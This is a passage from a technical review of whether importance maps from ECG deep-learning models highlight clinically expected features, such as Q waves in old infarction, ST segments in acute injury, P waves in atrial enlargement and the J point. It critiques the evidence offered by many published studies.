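Most infarctions in PTB-XL seem to be old. Wagner and colleagues describe the ones they studied as prior or chronic. Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, searched PTB-XL by hand for acute infarctions with confirmed ST elevation to test a model, and found 63. Maurer, Hempel and colleagues (2026), in *xGNN4MI*, used 3,441 infarction recordings from the same dataset. The 63 exclude acute infarctions without ST elevation, but the gap is still very large. Going by the clinical criteria, a network trained on PTB-XL's infarction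 label should produce a map centred on the start of the QRS complex. A map centred on the ST segment would need more explaining, although T-wave changes can persist long after an infarction.

In prior infarction, as in bundle branch block, a method that only follows wave height can look accurate. The Q wave is right next to the R peak, so such a method would miss the correct region by only a few hundredths of a second. In a lead with a QS wave, it wouldn't miss at all, because the QS wave is the largest deflection. In acute infarction, the ST segment is low compared with the QRS complex, so an importance map is less likely to highlight it by accident.

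Acute occlusions without ST elevation are harder to judge. Gustafsson and colleagues trained their model on emergency ECGs from Stockholm, for which angiographers had confirmed each occlusion with a catheter. In a separate test on 401 Brazilian ECGs, the model separated occlusions *with* ST elevation from controls with an AUROC of 0.96, and occlusions *without* it with an AUROC of 0.82. In the second group, the model relied on something other than the textbook sign, so an importance map could be faithful to the model and still puzzle a cardiologist. This model would be very good to explain because its labels are about as close to the truth as ECG labels get, but the paper's main text contains no importance maps.

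### Old infarctions in PTB-XL

Wagner and colleagues made their infarction maps with the plain gradient, which had passed their test on networks trained to measure one wave. Like their other maps, each combines the 100 ECGs with the highest predictions for a diagnosis. They mapped a small network with three convolutional layers and a much deeper one.

In inferior infarction, both networks' maps were brightest at the tip and first half of the Q wave in aVL, II, aVF and III. A clinician would look in II, III and aVF, but not in aVL. However, aVL equals half the difference between I and III, so a Q wave in III contributes an upward deflection to aVL. The brightness in aVL may be another case of a network using one signal that appears in several limb leads.

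In anterior infarction, which affects the front wall, nearly all the importance fell in V1 and V2, between the onset of the QRS complex and the R peak. The R peak scored highest and the onset slightly lower. The R peak is relevant because the R wave in V1 and V2 tends to be small or missing in these patients, which produces a QS wave. The plain gradient can give a high score to a wave that has almost vanished because it doesn't multiply by the voltage. Lead V3, which the criteria also include, received little importance.

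Some of the importance given to the QRS complex may come from the method rather than from what the networks learned, since even the plain gradient gives it considerable importance in networks that measure other waves. But a general preference for the QRS complex doesn't explain why the highlighted leads shifted from the limb leads in inferior infarction to V1 and V2 in anterior infarction, or why the inferior maps peaked at the Q wave instead of the much taller R wave. The two networks also agreed closely, despite their different designs.

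Agreement with clinical criteria is less well measured than importance itself. Wagner and colleagues scored every lead and segment, then judged that the highest scores fit the criteria "very well". They drew no reference mask for infarction and calculated no chance level, so we can't tell how much better the fit is than chance. Their table also favours short segments, such as the Q peak and the R peak.

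A second experiment tested whether the maps carry information about the infarction's location. The researchers trained a network on five broad diagnoses, including infarction, without labels for which wall was affected. A clustering algorithm then sorted the maps from 702 anterior and 1,250 inferior infarctions into two groups. The groups matched the true location in 90% of cases, compared with 75% when the algorithm sorted the ECGs themselves and 61% when it sorted the network's internal features. Calling every infarction inferior would be right 64% of the time. The researchers also chose the clustering settings that best matched the true labels, so 90% is a best case. Still, the maps clearly differed between the two locations.

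Wagner and colleagues clustered the maps for anteroseptal infarctions, which affect the front wall of the heart and the septum, into two groups that differed mainly in whether any R wave remained in V1 to V3. In the small network's results, women made up 69% of the group with a remaining R wave, compared with 53% of all anteroseptal cases. The network also assigned this group a lower average probability of anterior infarction (0.27, against 0.72 for all anteroseptal cases) and a higher average probability of a normal ECG (0.41, against 0.09).

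The researchers then examined ten of the women's ECGs in detail and concluded that all ten were normal variants by modern standards. The original annotators had labelled them as infarctions because the R wave grew too little from one chest lead to the next, which was an accepted sign at the time. Because the network learned from these labels, a map that highlights the R wave in V1 and V2 may match the annotators' criteria perfectly and still highlight a sign that cardiologists no longer trust.

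Wagner and colleagues also tested directly whether their networks respond to pathological Q waves, and the answer agreed with the maps.

### Do the highlighted leads fit the location?

Two studies from 2026 looked only at which leads mattered, using many more ECGs than the usual handful of examples. Maurer and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which treats the leads as connected points, and used GNNExplainer to score how much each point and connection mattered to the prediction. Their network cuts the signal into 400 ms pieces, each long enough to hold a Q wave, an ST segment and much of a T wave, and they report the scores by lead, so the results can't show which wave mattered.

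The scores were averaged over every ECG that the network had classified correctly, rather than over hand-picked examples. Of these ECGs, some of them normal, 535 came from PTB-XL and 425 from a population study in north-eastern Germany. In anteroseptal infarction, leads V1, V2 and V3 scored highest, as the criteria predict. In inferior infarction, the three highest-scoring leads were III, aVR and II in PTB-XL and III, aVF and aVR in the German recordings.

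Lead aVR isn't an inferior lead. Maurer and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a risk of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, but the study they cite also found that ST elevation in aVR is infrequent and doesn't predict infarction. It seems more likely that the network can use either aVR or lead II, because aVR contains lead II's signal.

They also computed importance scores for a network of the same design trained on only five broad diagnoses. Leads III and aVR again scored highest in inferior infarctions, but they also scored highest in *anteroseptal* infarctions, where V1 to V3 should have. The highest-scoring leads matched the anatomy in both types only when the training labels specified the infarction's location. Comparing the front leads with the inferior ones helps a network separate anteroseptal from inferior infarctions, but a network that only has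 to detect infarction can use any feature that infarctions share.

This seems to conflict with the clustering experiment, in which maps from a broadly trained network did separate the two locations. The studies used different networks and different explanation methods, so we can't tell which is responsible. GNNExplainer's average scores per lead also contain far less detail than a full importance map, and the two locations might have differed in that detail.

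On the German recordings, the averaged lead scores closely resembled those from PTB-XL, but the network recognised only 32% of the normal ECGs, and more than half of the ECGs it classified as inferior infarction were something else. The averages stayed plausible while the classifier was failing because they include only correct predictions. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that sensible lead scores don't guarantee that a network will work on new patients.

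*MSAIC-Net* reports the other large analysis, in which lead V2 mattered most for detecting infarction across all 2,482 PTB-XL test recordings. The researchers repeated it on 1,424 ECG segments from University of Virginia patients in whom magnetic resonance imaging had confirmed or ruled out scars. V2 again mattered most, followed by V1 and lead I. The importance values are measured drops in performance, so they don't depend on gradients or wave height.

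The paper, however, argued that the ranking fits clinical knowledge only after seeing the results. V2 faces the septum and the front wall, where infarctions often leave Q waves, so the paper calls its importance "clinically plausible". But the ranking pools infarctions from every wall, and a high rank for V2 could hardly have counted against the network. Lead III ranked low in PTB-XL even though many of the infarctions there are inferior. The limb leads carry overlapping information, so this doesn't show that the network missed inferior changes. As with the graph network, the ranking also doesn't show whether V2 matters because of its Q wave, R wave or ST segment.

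### Acute injury in emergency patients

The best-known maps for acute infarction come from a network that predicts the result of a troponin blood test. *Deep learning augmented ECG analysis to identify biomarker-defined myocardial injury* (Chaudhari, Mayfield and colleagues, 2023) used 64,728 ECGs from 32,479 patients in San Francisco, each recorded within the two hours before a troponin result. The network predicted whether troponin was at least 0.02 µg/L, with an AUROC of 0.783. The maps were made with guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values at each step back through the network.

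In patients with raised troponin, the maps highlighted mainly the ST segment and the T wave, and less strongly the Q wave and the region around the P wave. One would hope to see this pattern in acute injury. In a patient with normal troponin, the map was more even, with some colour on the ends of the T wave and the P wave.

However, these statements rest on four ECGs, three positive and one negative, which the researchers selected as representative. After looking at the maps, they picked the "most active" 4.1 seconds from four of the twelve leads. The three positive patients had troponin levels of 50, 23 and 7 µg/L, which are 350 to 2,500 times the threshold. Such patients are the most likely to have obvious ST changes, so we can learn little from them about patients just above the threshold. The researchers described the maps in words and didn't calculate how much importance fell on any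 part of the beat.

In the study by Chaudhari and colleagues, some positive ECGs had no visible ST changes, but the maps still highlighted the ST segment. They suggest that the network may detect patterns there that people can't see. Alternatively, the network may use the ST segment in every ECG, or guided backpropagation may tend to highlight it. Comparing the positive maps with many negative ones would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper shows only one negative map.

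The colour around the P wave surprised the researchers, who call for further study if others can replicate it. The stretch before the QRS complex is the baseline for measuring the ST segment, so some importance there would be reasonable. The P wave itself might also reflect age or long-standing heart disease. Patients with a raised troponin were older (median age 68, compared with 60). Kidney disease, heart muscle inflammation and other conditions can raise troponin without any blocked artery, and the network was not trained to distinguish these causes from an infarction.

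Results from networks given only one lead support this doubt. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.740 for aVF to 0.773 for aVR, nearly as high as with all twelve leads. Regional ST elevation should be hard to detect from one fixed lead, since it appears in different leads depending on which artery is blocked. Much of what the full network uses is probably visible in every lead, which fits general signs of a sick heart better than a local occlusion.

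In *Unlocking the black box*, a conference abstract, Krishna, Lang and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained to detect ischaemia in patients who came to a Boston hospital's emergency department with chest pain. The training data contained 29,001 ECGs, of which 1,746 showed ischaemia, and the network's AUROC was 0.83. The researchers laid three kinds of map over the ECGs: Grad-CAM, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad × SIGN.

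The three methods marked different regions of the same ECG, but according to the abstract, all of them highlighted clinically relevant regions. Both can be true, but together they suggest that "clinically relevant" is too easy a standard, because we learn little about any one map if three different maps of the same ECG all meet it. The abstract doesn't give the number of ECGs examined or a measure of agreement. The researchers say their next step is a systematic evaluation with clinical experts.

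Gumpfer and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in their ischaemia classifier. The emergency-department study shows that it also occurs when patients may have a blocked artery, which is when a doctor would want to use the map.

### What the example pictures can show

Other recent studies offer pictures of importance maps for infarction as evidence that a network uses the right signs, but some of these pictures are too coarse to tell one sign from another.

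*ECG-IMN* describes a network with a built-in explanation. For each ECG, a deep network generates a separate linear classifier with one weight for every voltage. The classifier multiplies each voltage by its weight, then adds the products and a constant to produce the output. The importance map is the list of these products. When separating infarctions from normal ECGs in PTB-XL, one version reached an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.970 for an ordinary network.

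The paper calls the resulting maps faithful by design, and the products do add up exactly to the output, apart from the constant. But the maps don't show how the deep network set the weights. Suppose that when the ST segment is raised, the network gives a weight of 1 to an R peak of 1.5 mV and 0 to everything else. The output is then 1.5, and the map is blank except at the R peak. If the ST segment returns to the baseline, the network sets that weight to 0 and the output falls to 0. Whether the output is 1.5 or 0 depends entirely on the ST segment, even though its score is 0.

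The evidence about infarction is a single example ECG that the researchers chose. They suggest smoothing its scores over a window of about half a second. The time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave is typically around 0.4 seconds, so this smoothing can mix the scores for a Q wave with those for an ST elevation. The researchers leave a comparison with regions marked by experts to future work.

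Tahsin, Adarbah and Noore (2026), in *X-Beat*, used 928 images of paper ECGs from a heart hospital in Multan, Pakistan, with separate classes for infarction (239 images) and a history of infarction (172 images). Comparing these two classes could have made a better test, because if the network used the clinical signs, its maps should highlight the ST segment in the first class and the Q wave in the second. But the researchers show Grad-CAM maps for only four correctly classified images. The text describes these as one normal ECG, two with a history of infarction and one with another abnormality, so there is no current infarction to compare. The researchers state that the colour falls on meaningful parts of the trace, but they do not measure this.

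The maps couldn't have separated Q waves from the ST segment anyway. The researchers shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels. If a printout shows ten seconds from left to right, as is common, each pixel covers about 45 ms, so a 40 ms Q wave is less than one pixel wide. The last layer of their network divides the image into a seven-by-seven grid, and each cell then spans about 1.4 seconds, longer than a whole heartbeat at most heart rates.

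Tahsin and colleagues ran two numerical checks. The maps from the trained network had practically no correlation with those from an untrained one (−0.038), so the colours reflect something learned. They also masked parts of the image and measured the drop in the network's confidence, which was 0.599 for the centre, where most of the trace is, and 0.559 for the borders. The researchers concede that the wider structure of the image may contribute to the predictions. Some of the network's 92% accuracy on the test images might therefore come from the edges of the page.

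Describing the highlighted regions broadly can also make a match with clinical features almost certain. *Temporal trends in myocardial ischemia risk estimated from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, a study of health check-ups, reports that Grad-CAM maps of ECGs with ST-T changes or infarction highlighted the QRS complexes and ST segments, and describes both as clinically relevant. When an infarction's age is unknown, these two regions include the expected features whether it is old or new.

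### How strong the evidence is

There is moderate evidence that importance maps can be plausible for prior infarction. Most of it comes from Wagner and colleagues, whose maps for groups of patients highlight the correct part of the beat, in mostly correct leads, for two networks. The lead scores from Göttingen give evidence for the location but not for the wave. All the evidence about waves comes from one dataset, one explanation method and the ECGs with the most confident predictions, and no study has measured overlap with a Q-wave mask.

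The evidence that scores fall on the ST segment in acute infarction is weak. The published maps that do so come from a few selected patients with very high troponin, and the emergency-department comparison suggests that a different method might have highlighted something else. A convincing test would need ECGs with occlusions confirmed by catheter, masks that specify both the wave and the lead, and results for missed cases and false alarms as well as correct predictions. Gustafsson and colleagues already have 1,583 ECGs with confirmed occlusions. Some of these have no ST elevation, and for them even cardiologists are unsure what the map should show.

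## In atrial enlargement, do the scores fall on the P wave?

Atrial enlargement is a harder test for an importance map than infarction, because clinicians diagnose it from the P wave, one of the smallest waves on the trace. A method that favours tall waves should miss the P wave, so high scores there are hard to dismiss as a side effect of the method. When Wagner and colleagues trained networks to measure P-wave height, integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM still gave the R peak the most importance. Scores can still match a low-voltage feature, though, since 11 of 13 methods beat chance on the PR interval in AV block.

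The expected map depends on where the labels came from. In PTB-XL, cardiologists labelled the ECGs by reading them, so a network that reproduces their label for atrial enlargement should rely mainly on the P wave. Other researchers take the label from ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), so their networks can properly use any sign that tends to accompany a large atrium, such as a thickened left ventricle. A map for one of these networks could highlight the QRS complex, and so not match the clinical criteria, without being wrong.

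### Signs of a large atrium outside the P wave

Such signs can be more useful than the P wave. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Electrocardiographic Features to Identify Left Atrial Enlargement*, studied 2,206 young men in the Taiwanese military, 107 of whom had a left atrium wider than 4 cm on ultrasound. The P wave lasted 106 ms on average in those men and 107 ms in the others. A model given 26 standard ECG measurements reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for P-wave duration alone. It gave the most weight to the height of the R wave in leads aVL and I and to the QT interval, though the direction of the P wave also had a large weight.

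Hsu and colleagues attribute the tall R waves to stronger electrical activity on the left side of the heart. Body build may be a simpler explanation. The men with large atria weighed 11 kg more on average, and their R waves were taller in leads I and aVL but shorter in leads II, III and aVF. This means the heart's main electrical direction has turned to the left, which is common in heavier people. The evidence is limited because only 19 men in the test group had a large atrium and because model weights aren't importance maps.

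Two earlier studies of neural networks for detecting left atrial enlargement did not include importance maps. *Detection of Left Atrial Enlargement Using a Convolutional Neural Network-Enabled Electrocardiogram* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) used ECGs and ultrasound scans from 3,391 people over 65 in Guangzhou. On 100 test ECGs, half from people with an enlarged left atrium, the network had an AUROC of 0.949. It detected 84% of the enlarged atria, while physicians reading the same ECGs detected 38%.

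Lou, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 101,077 ECGs from a Taipei hospital in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiogram Estimates Left Atrium Enlargement*. Its AUROC ranged from 0.81 for mild enlargement to 0.90 for severe. The ECG machine's built-in rules were barely better than chance, flagging 12 to 16% of the enlarged atria and 11 to 13% of the others.

Both groups name the lack of an explanation as a limitation. Maps would have been especially interesting here because the networks found something that physicians and written rules had missed, and it may not have come from the atrium. In Guangzhou, 67% of the people with enlarged atria had a body mass index of 25 or more, compared with 32% of the rest. The network did about as well when Jiang and colleagues adjusted the atrial diameter for body size, so build is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Taipei, 496 of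 the 7,611 patients in one test group already had atrial fibrillation, which often goes with a large left atrium and removes the P wave, so a good map for these patients could hardly highlight one.

### Predicting the volume of the left atrium

The best importance maps for atrial size come from Brody, Yogeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms*. They used 48,300 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, who had an ECG and a heart MRI on the same day. They excluded anyone whose ECG showed atrial fibrillation. They trained models on 45% of the participants, used 5% to choose between models and tested on the other 50%. The input was a median beat from eight leads.

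The networks predicted the volume of the left atrium at its smallest and at its largest, and its emptying function, the share of the maximum volume that it expels. The researchers then averaged Grad-CAM maps over the 50 ECGs with the largest predicted volumes, or the lowest predicted emptying function:

| Prediction | Mean on MRI | Mean error | Correlation with MRI | Where the importance fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
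| Minimum volume | 29.0 mL | 8.6 mL | 0.50 | Second half of the P wave, then the R peak and the rise of the T wave |
| Maximum volume | 72.5 mL | 14.8 mL | 0.50 | The whole P wave, mainly its first half |
| Emptying function | 61.0% | 5.7 points | 0.40 | P wave to QRS complex, mainly the PQ segment |

The PQ segment is the nearly flat stretch between the P wave and the QRS complex.

A correlation of 0.50 means the predictions account for about a quarter of the variation in volume. In a mixed-ethnicity American cohort, the correlations fell to between 0.30 and 0.34, but the maps showed the same patterns.

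This is good evidence that importance can fall on the P wave even when the labels leave the network free to use other parts of the ECG. Grad-CAM tended to highlight the R peak in Wagner and colleagues' tests, so the method alone probably doesn't explain the importance on the P wave. The map for minimum volume fits the clinical criteria well, because the left atrium shapes the end of the P wave.

The map for maximum volume fits less well, since the first half of the P wave comes mostly from the right atrium. Brody and colleagues treat the difference between the two maps as an insight into how the atrium works, but it may be too fine for Grad-CAM to resolve. Going by the network design they describe, each point in the last convolutional layer combines at least 100 ms of the trace, about the length of a P wave, and more than a full beat with the longest filters they tried. A peak over the first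 half could therefore reflect something in the second half. They also averaged the predictions over five networks but made each map from only one, and another network's map might have peaked elsewhere.

Brody and colleagues checked the maps by setting the highest-scoring 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the signal to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy. For comparison, they zeroed the same share at random five times. In the main text, they describe the loss as "substantially greater" for the high-scoring regions, but they leave the figures to the supplement. Random removal often hits stretches that are already close to zero, so even a large difference would show only that the P wave matters more than an average part of the beat. The check is weakest for the PQ segment, because setting a nearly flat stretch to zero changes little.

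The maps highlight the P wave, which clinicians also inspect, but the networks don't seem to measure it as clinicians do. In the American cohort, the networks' predictions had correlations below 0.2 with the terminal force in V1, the standard measure of the end of the P wave. The atrial volumes measured by MRI were just as weakly related to terminal force, so the networks may have been right to use something else. Some of what they use may reflect general health, because the predicted volumes, unlike the measured ones, shared genetic influences with body mass index and type 2 diabetes. A highlighted P wave doesn't show this, and the researchers caution that such maps can't confirm that a network uses a feature in a physiologically meaningful way.

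### Mitral stenosis and the right atrium

Mitral stenosis, a narrowing of the valve between the left atrium and ventricle, typically enlarges the left atrium. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) describes a network trained on ultrasound reports, whose Shapley values were summed over each part of the heartbeat. For mitral stenosis, the P wave and the QRS complex scored highest. Patients the network rated high-risk also had wider P waves, smaller R waves and deeper S waves.

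The paper defines the parts of the beat by fixed distances from the R peak, and its P-wave window runs from 250 to 100 ms before the peak. In a typical beat, the P wave starts about 200 ms before the R peak. If it lasts 120 ms, its last 20 ms fall in the window for the PR segment. A wider P wave has more of its end outside the P-wave window, and that end reflects left atrial activity. The P wave's score may therefore be too low in the patients with the clearest signs of atrial enlargement.

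No published study appears to examine importance maps for right atrial enlargement. The closest evidence concerns chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that can strain the right side of the heart. *Automated diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease using deep learning* presents maps for four patients, made with a gradient-based method called FullGrad, and reports that they highlight mainly the P wave. The paper links this to changes in the blood vessels of the lungs, which would affect the right atrium. In the example it describes, however, the most relevant feature was a P wave with two humps. Lou and colleagues list this notched shape as a sign of *left* atrial enlargement, whereas the usual sign of right atrial enlargement is a tall P wave. The map may accurately show what the network used, but it is poor evidence that the network detects strain on the right atrium.

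### Flutter, tachycardia and future fibrillation

Disorders of atrial rhythm provide a related test. In typical atrial flutter, an electrical impulse circles through a strip of the right atrium called the cavotricuspid isthmus, and doctors can usually stop it by burning a line across the strip. Other atrial tachycardias, which are also fast rhythms that start in the atria, are harder to treat. Sau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence*, trained a network to tell the two apart, using labels from catheter studies inside the heart. It was right in 86% of 57 test patients, compared with a median of 79% for specialists.

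Sau and colleagues show a plain gradient map for one ECG of each kind. In both, the importance fell on the atrial waves, with little on the QRS complex or T wave. This is expected, because the QRS complex carries little information about the path of an impulse in the atria. However, atrial waves in flutter run almost continuously, so nearly any highlight between the ventricular waves would count as a match.

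The supplementary maps include several ECGs that the network misclassified. In one, the QRS complex scored highly, which the researchers suggest may explain the error. In the others, the high scores fell outside the QRS complex and T wave, so the network can misclassify an ECG even when neither scores highly.

Researchers have also trained networks to predict atrial fibrillation from an ECG recorded in normal rhythm, but the importance maps differ between studies. Mrak, Naji and Dinevski (2026) reviewed 19 such studies in *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*. The end of the P wave had the greatest effect in one study, and the P wave and its surroundings did in others. In a study that used LRP, the T wave, ST segment and P wave were most important. Amplitude bias doesn't easily explain the LRP result, because that bias should have put the QRS complex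 first.

Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical applicability of an artificial intelligence prediction algorithm*, predicted fibrillation one, two or four weeks ahead and made Grad-CAM maps for a few randomly chosen ECGs. The brightest areas were a QRS complex in the one-week example, a T wave in the two-week example and one of each in the four-week example. A P wave was highlighted only in the one-week example, and only faintly. The researchers note that a wide QRS complex is associated with later fibrillation. But each recording contains many nearly identical beats, and a network that relied on QRS width should have used all of them. Highlighting on only one complex suggests that the map is unstable or that something else about that beat mattered.

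Age is another possible explanation for importance outside the P wave. The patients who developed fibrillation were about 70 on average, compared with 57 in the comparison group. Kim and colleagues tried adding age and sex to their network's input, using the average age and leaving sex blank where these weren't recorded. Performance changed by up to about 1%, and they concluded that neither was a confounding factor. That doesn't follow, because the network may already have worked out age and sex from the trace, and Brody and colleagues note that ECGs predict both well.

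This task has no single correct map. Mrak and colleagues reported that people with a high predicted risk tended to have longer and larger P waves, but also slightly wider QRS complexes and flatter ST segments. A map centred on the end of the P wave is easier to connect with atrial disease, but it is not necessarily more faithful to the model.

### Can a map highlight a P wave that isn't there?

In atrial fibrillation, the clinical sign is a missing P wave. Rawshani, Rawshani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating deep learning with ECG, heart rate variability and demographic data*, trained networks on three public datasets. They report that the maps highlight "the absence of the P-wave" in patients with fibrillation and well-defined P waves in people without it. *Transforming label-efficient decoding of healthcare wearables with self-supervised learning* makes a similar claim about absent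 P waves, based on a Grad-CAM map of one recording.

A small example shows what such a map can and can't express. Suppose a classifier detects fibrillation only from the voltage P at the moment when a P wave should occur:

S = 1 − 5 × P

A patient with fibrillation has P = 0, so S = 1. A healthy person with a P wave of 0.15 mV has S = 0.25. The methods score that moment as follows:

| Method | Fibrillation, P = 0 | Healthy, P = 0.15 mV |
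|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, absolute value | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | −0.75 |
| Integrated gradients from a flat line | 0 | −0.75 |
| Integrated gradients from the healthy beat | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gradient × SIGN | 5 or −5, depending on noise | −5 |

The plain gradient gives both people the same score. It marks a moment when a change in voltage would change the output, and the reader has to look at the trace underneath to see whether a P wave is there. Rawshani and colleagues' two findings, absent P waves in one group and visible ones in the other, could therefore come from maps that are identical at that point. The researchers show only lead V6 and didn't test whether the missing wave affected the output.

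Integrated gradients with a flat line as the baseline can give a visible P wave a score against atrial fibrillation, as Bender and colleagues found in their normal recordings. But the method can't highlight a missing P wave, just as it couldn't highlight the flat T wave in the earlier example.

This may explain a disagreement in *ExECG* (2026), which presents a software package for explaining ECG networks. In one lead of a fibrillation example, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM all highlighted where the P wave would be, while integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++ highlighted other regions. The paper takes the agreement among four methods as a sign that the classifier relies on the P wave, but the four are far from independent, because SmoothGrad averages plain gradients and Guided Grad-CAM incorporates Grad-CAM. If integrated gradients started from a flat line, it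 would have missed an absent P wave even if the classifier used nothing else.

In fibrillation, f waves usually run through the stretch before the QRS complex, and a network may respond to them instead of the missing P wave. In Grad-CAM, the highlighting may also have spread from the neighbouring QRS complex. Adding a synthetic P wave and checking whether the output falls would directly test whether the network responds to the P wave's absence.

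In normal rhythm, high importance on a flat stretch of the ECG can reflect the length of that stretch. Brody and colleagues' map for emptying function marks the PQ segment, so the network could be measuring the PR interval, which ends where the segment does. It probably doesn't measure only that, because in the British test group the PR interval had no association with later atrial fibrillation, while each standard deviation of better predicted emptying went with a 24% lower risk. Brody and colleagues suggest that the network detects the electrical recovery of the atria, which partly occurs during this segment and produces a very small voltage.

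## Can a map single out the J point or explain non-specific ST-T changes?

A P wave lasts about a tenth of a second, so an importance map has a fair chance of highlighting it. The J point is harder to single out because it is a single instant at the end of the QRS complex. Non-specific ST-T changes pose the opposite problem, since they can appear anywhere between the J point and the end of the T wave, in almost any lead.

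Doctors can't place the J point exactly either. Hicks and colleagues had two cardiologists measure the QRS duration, which ends at the J point, in 20 ECGs. Even after correction for each cardiologist's tendency to measure long or short, their measurements differed from a commercial program's by an average of 12 and 8 ms. A map accurate to within about 10 ms of the J point would be precise enough for clinical use.

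### How much time one Grad-CAM value covers

A Grad-CAM map has one value for each position in the layer it comes from, and most networks shorten the time axis before that layer. The networks in *Signal or noise?* halve it every two layers, and five halvings shorten it 32-fold. Each value, or cell, then covers 32 samples of the ECG:

| Samples per second | Length of one cell | Cells in a ten-second ECG | Cells in a 1.2-second median beat |
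|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 64 ms | 156 | 19 |
| 250 | 128 ms | 78 | 9 |
| 100 | 320 ms | 31 | 4 |

At 500 samples per second, a map cell that contains the J point also contains the end of the QRS complex, the start of the ST segment, or both. At 100 samples per second, the rate many PTB-XL studies use, one cell is longer than the average ST segment and T wave combined (288 ms).

Readers can't see these cells in the finished picture because software fills in the values between them. *CoAt-Mixer*, a network that detects left ventricular hypertrophy, produces a Grad-CAM map of 125 values, which its developers stretch over an image of the ECG. If the recording lasts ten seconds, each value covers 80 ms, but the colours change smoothly.

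If the software draws straight lines between the values, the map's brightest point always falls at the centre of a cell. The J point can be up to 32 ms from the nearest centre at 500 samples per second, and up to 160 ms at 100. The distance depends on when the recording started. Averaging the maps of many beats from a ten-second ECG reduces this error, since each beat lines up differently with the cells, but the average is still blurred. Averaging doesn't reduce the error for median beats that a machine always centres in the same way.

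### Blur from the network and from smoothing

A map with short cells can still be imprecise because each cell draws on a much longer stretch of signal. Hicks and colleagues used filters 50 samples (100 ms) long so that a single filter could cover both the P wave and the QRS complex. Their network applies 16 of these filters in succession, so each position in the last filter's output can draw on at least 785 samples (1.57 seconds), which is longer than the 1.2-second beat the network receives. The middle of that stretch usually has the most influence, but a bright spot at the J point could still reflect something in the T wave.

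Smoothing blurs the map further. *Signal or noise?* smoothed each map with a 31-sample (62 ms) filter before comparing explanation methods. The filter fits a curve to the scores in each window, which preserves peaks better than a plain average, but it still turns a single score of 1 at the J point into a hump about 0.07 high and 34 ms wide at half its height.

### Why gradient maps are finer but noisier

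The plain gradient and related methods give every sample its own score, so at 500 samples per second they could in principle mark the J point to within 2 ms. But neighbouring samples have almost the same voltage, and training does little to make the classifier rely on one rather than the other.

Suppose two neighbouring samples just after the J point, *a* and *b*, are both at 0.1 mV. One classifier computes 4 × a, and another computes 10 × a − 6 × b. Both give 0.4, and they will agree on nearly every real ECG. The slopes are 4 and 0 for the first classifier and 10 and −6 for the second. A map of the second would show a bright positive stripe next to a negative one, although neither has any clinical meaning. Some network layers add to the speckle by passing on only the largest value in each small group, which leaves the other samples in the group with a slope of zero.

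The signed slopes of neighbouring samples add up to 4 for both classifiers, which is why smoothing makes gradient maps more consistent. Smoothing also removes the fine timing that was the reason for using a gradient method. If the software takes absolute values before it smooths, the totals are 4 and 16, and the second classifier seems to rely on this part of the ECG four times as much as the first.

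Guided backpropagation produces sharper maps, but Ragonesi and colleagues point out that it emphasises details that strongly activate the network without focusing on a particular class. The J point is often a corner where a steep line meets a flat one. A network may respond to such corners in every ECG, so the map could mark the J point sharply whatever the diagnosis.

### Networks trained to measure the J point

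The best way to test a map of the J point is to train a network to measure the J point's height. Hicks and colleagues trained separate networks for seven ECG measurements, including J-point height in lead V5. They took the reference values from the same commercial program that they compared the cardiologists with. During training, they shifted each median beat by up to 40 ms in either direction so that a network couldn't rely on fixed positions in the recording.

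In a second group of 6,667 people, the network's estimates of J-point height were off by 5.8 µV on average, compared with 22.2 µV for always guessing the mean. The ECG machine records voltage in steps of 4.9 µV, so the average error was little more than one step. The network evidently learned to measure the J point, and a good map should show which part of the ECG it used.

We can't tell from the published maps how precisely they single out the J point. Hicks and colleagues write that for wave heights, their version of Grad-CAM correctly pinpoints the top of the wave. That fits the R and T waves, but the J point isn't a peak, and they didn't measure how far the brightest point on the map was from it. They also averaged the maps over the leads, so the maps can't show whether the network used lead V5.

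Their blanking experiment, which replaced one wave at a time with a straight line from its start to its end, is more informative:

| Measurement | Intact beat | No P wave | No QRS complex | No T wave | Guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-point height | 5.8 µV | 6.4 µV | 23.1 µV | 8.6 µV | 22.2 µV |
| T-wave height | 5.8 µV | 6.1 µV | 8.7 µV | 339 µV | 129 µV |

The T-wave result is easy to explain. A network that measures a flattened T wave correctly should output a height near zero, so its error should be about the height of the missing wave, which had a median of 327 µV in this group.

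When a straight line replaced the QRS complex, the network did no better than guessing, even though the line ended at the J point and left the voltage to be measured on the trace. The network probably needs the QRS complex to find the J point, although the unnatural shape of the beat may also have contributed to the failure. If the network does use the complex this way, a map that highlights it would be faithful, even though the voltage to be measured occurs at a single instant after the complex.

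### Nine methods on the same kind of task

Several of the same researchers later compared nine explanation methods on networks that predict ECG intervals and amplitudes (Storås, Mæland and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*). Medical experts judged the resulting heatmaps. The researchers also scored the heatmaps by disturbing parts of the signal and observing how the predictions changed. The methods included Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT.

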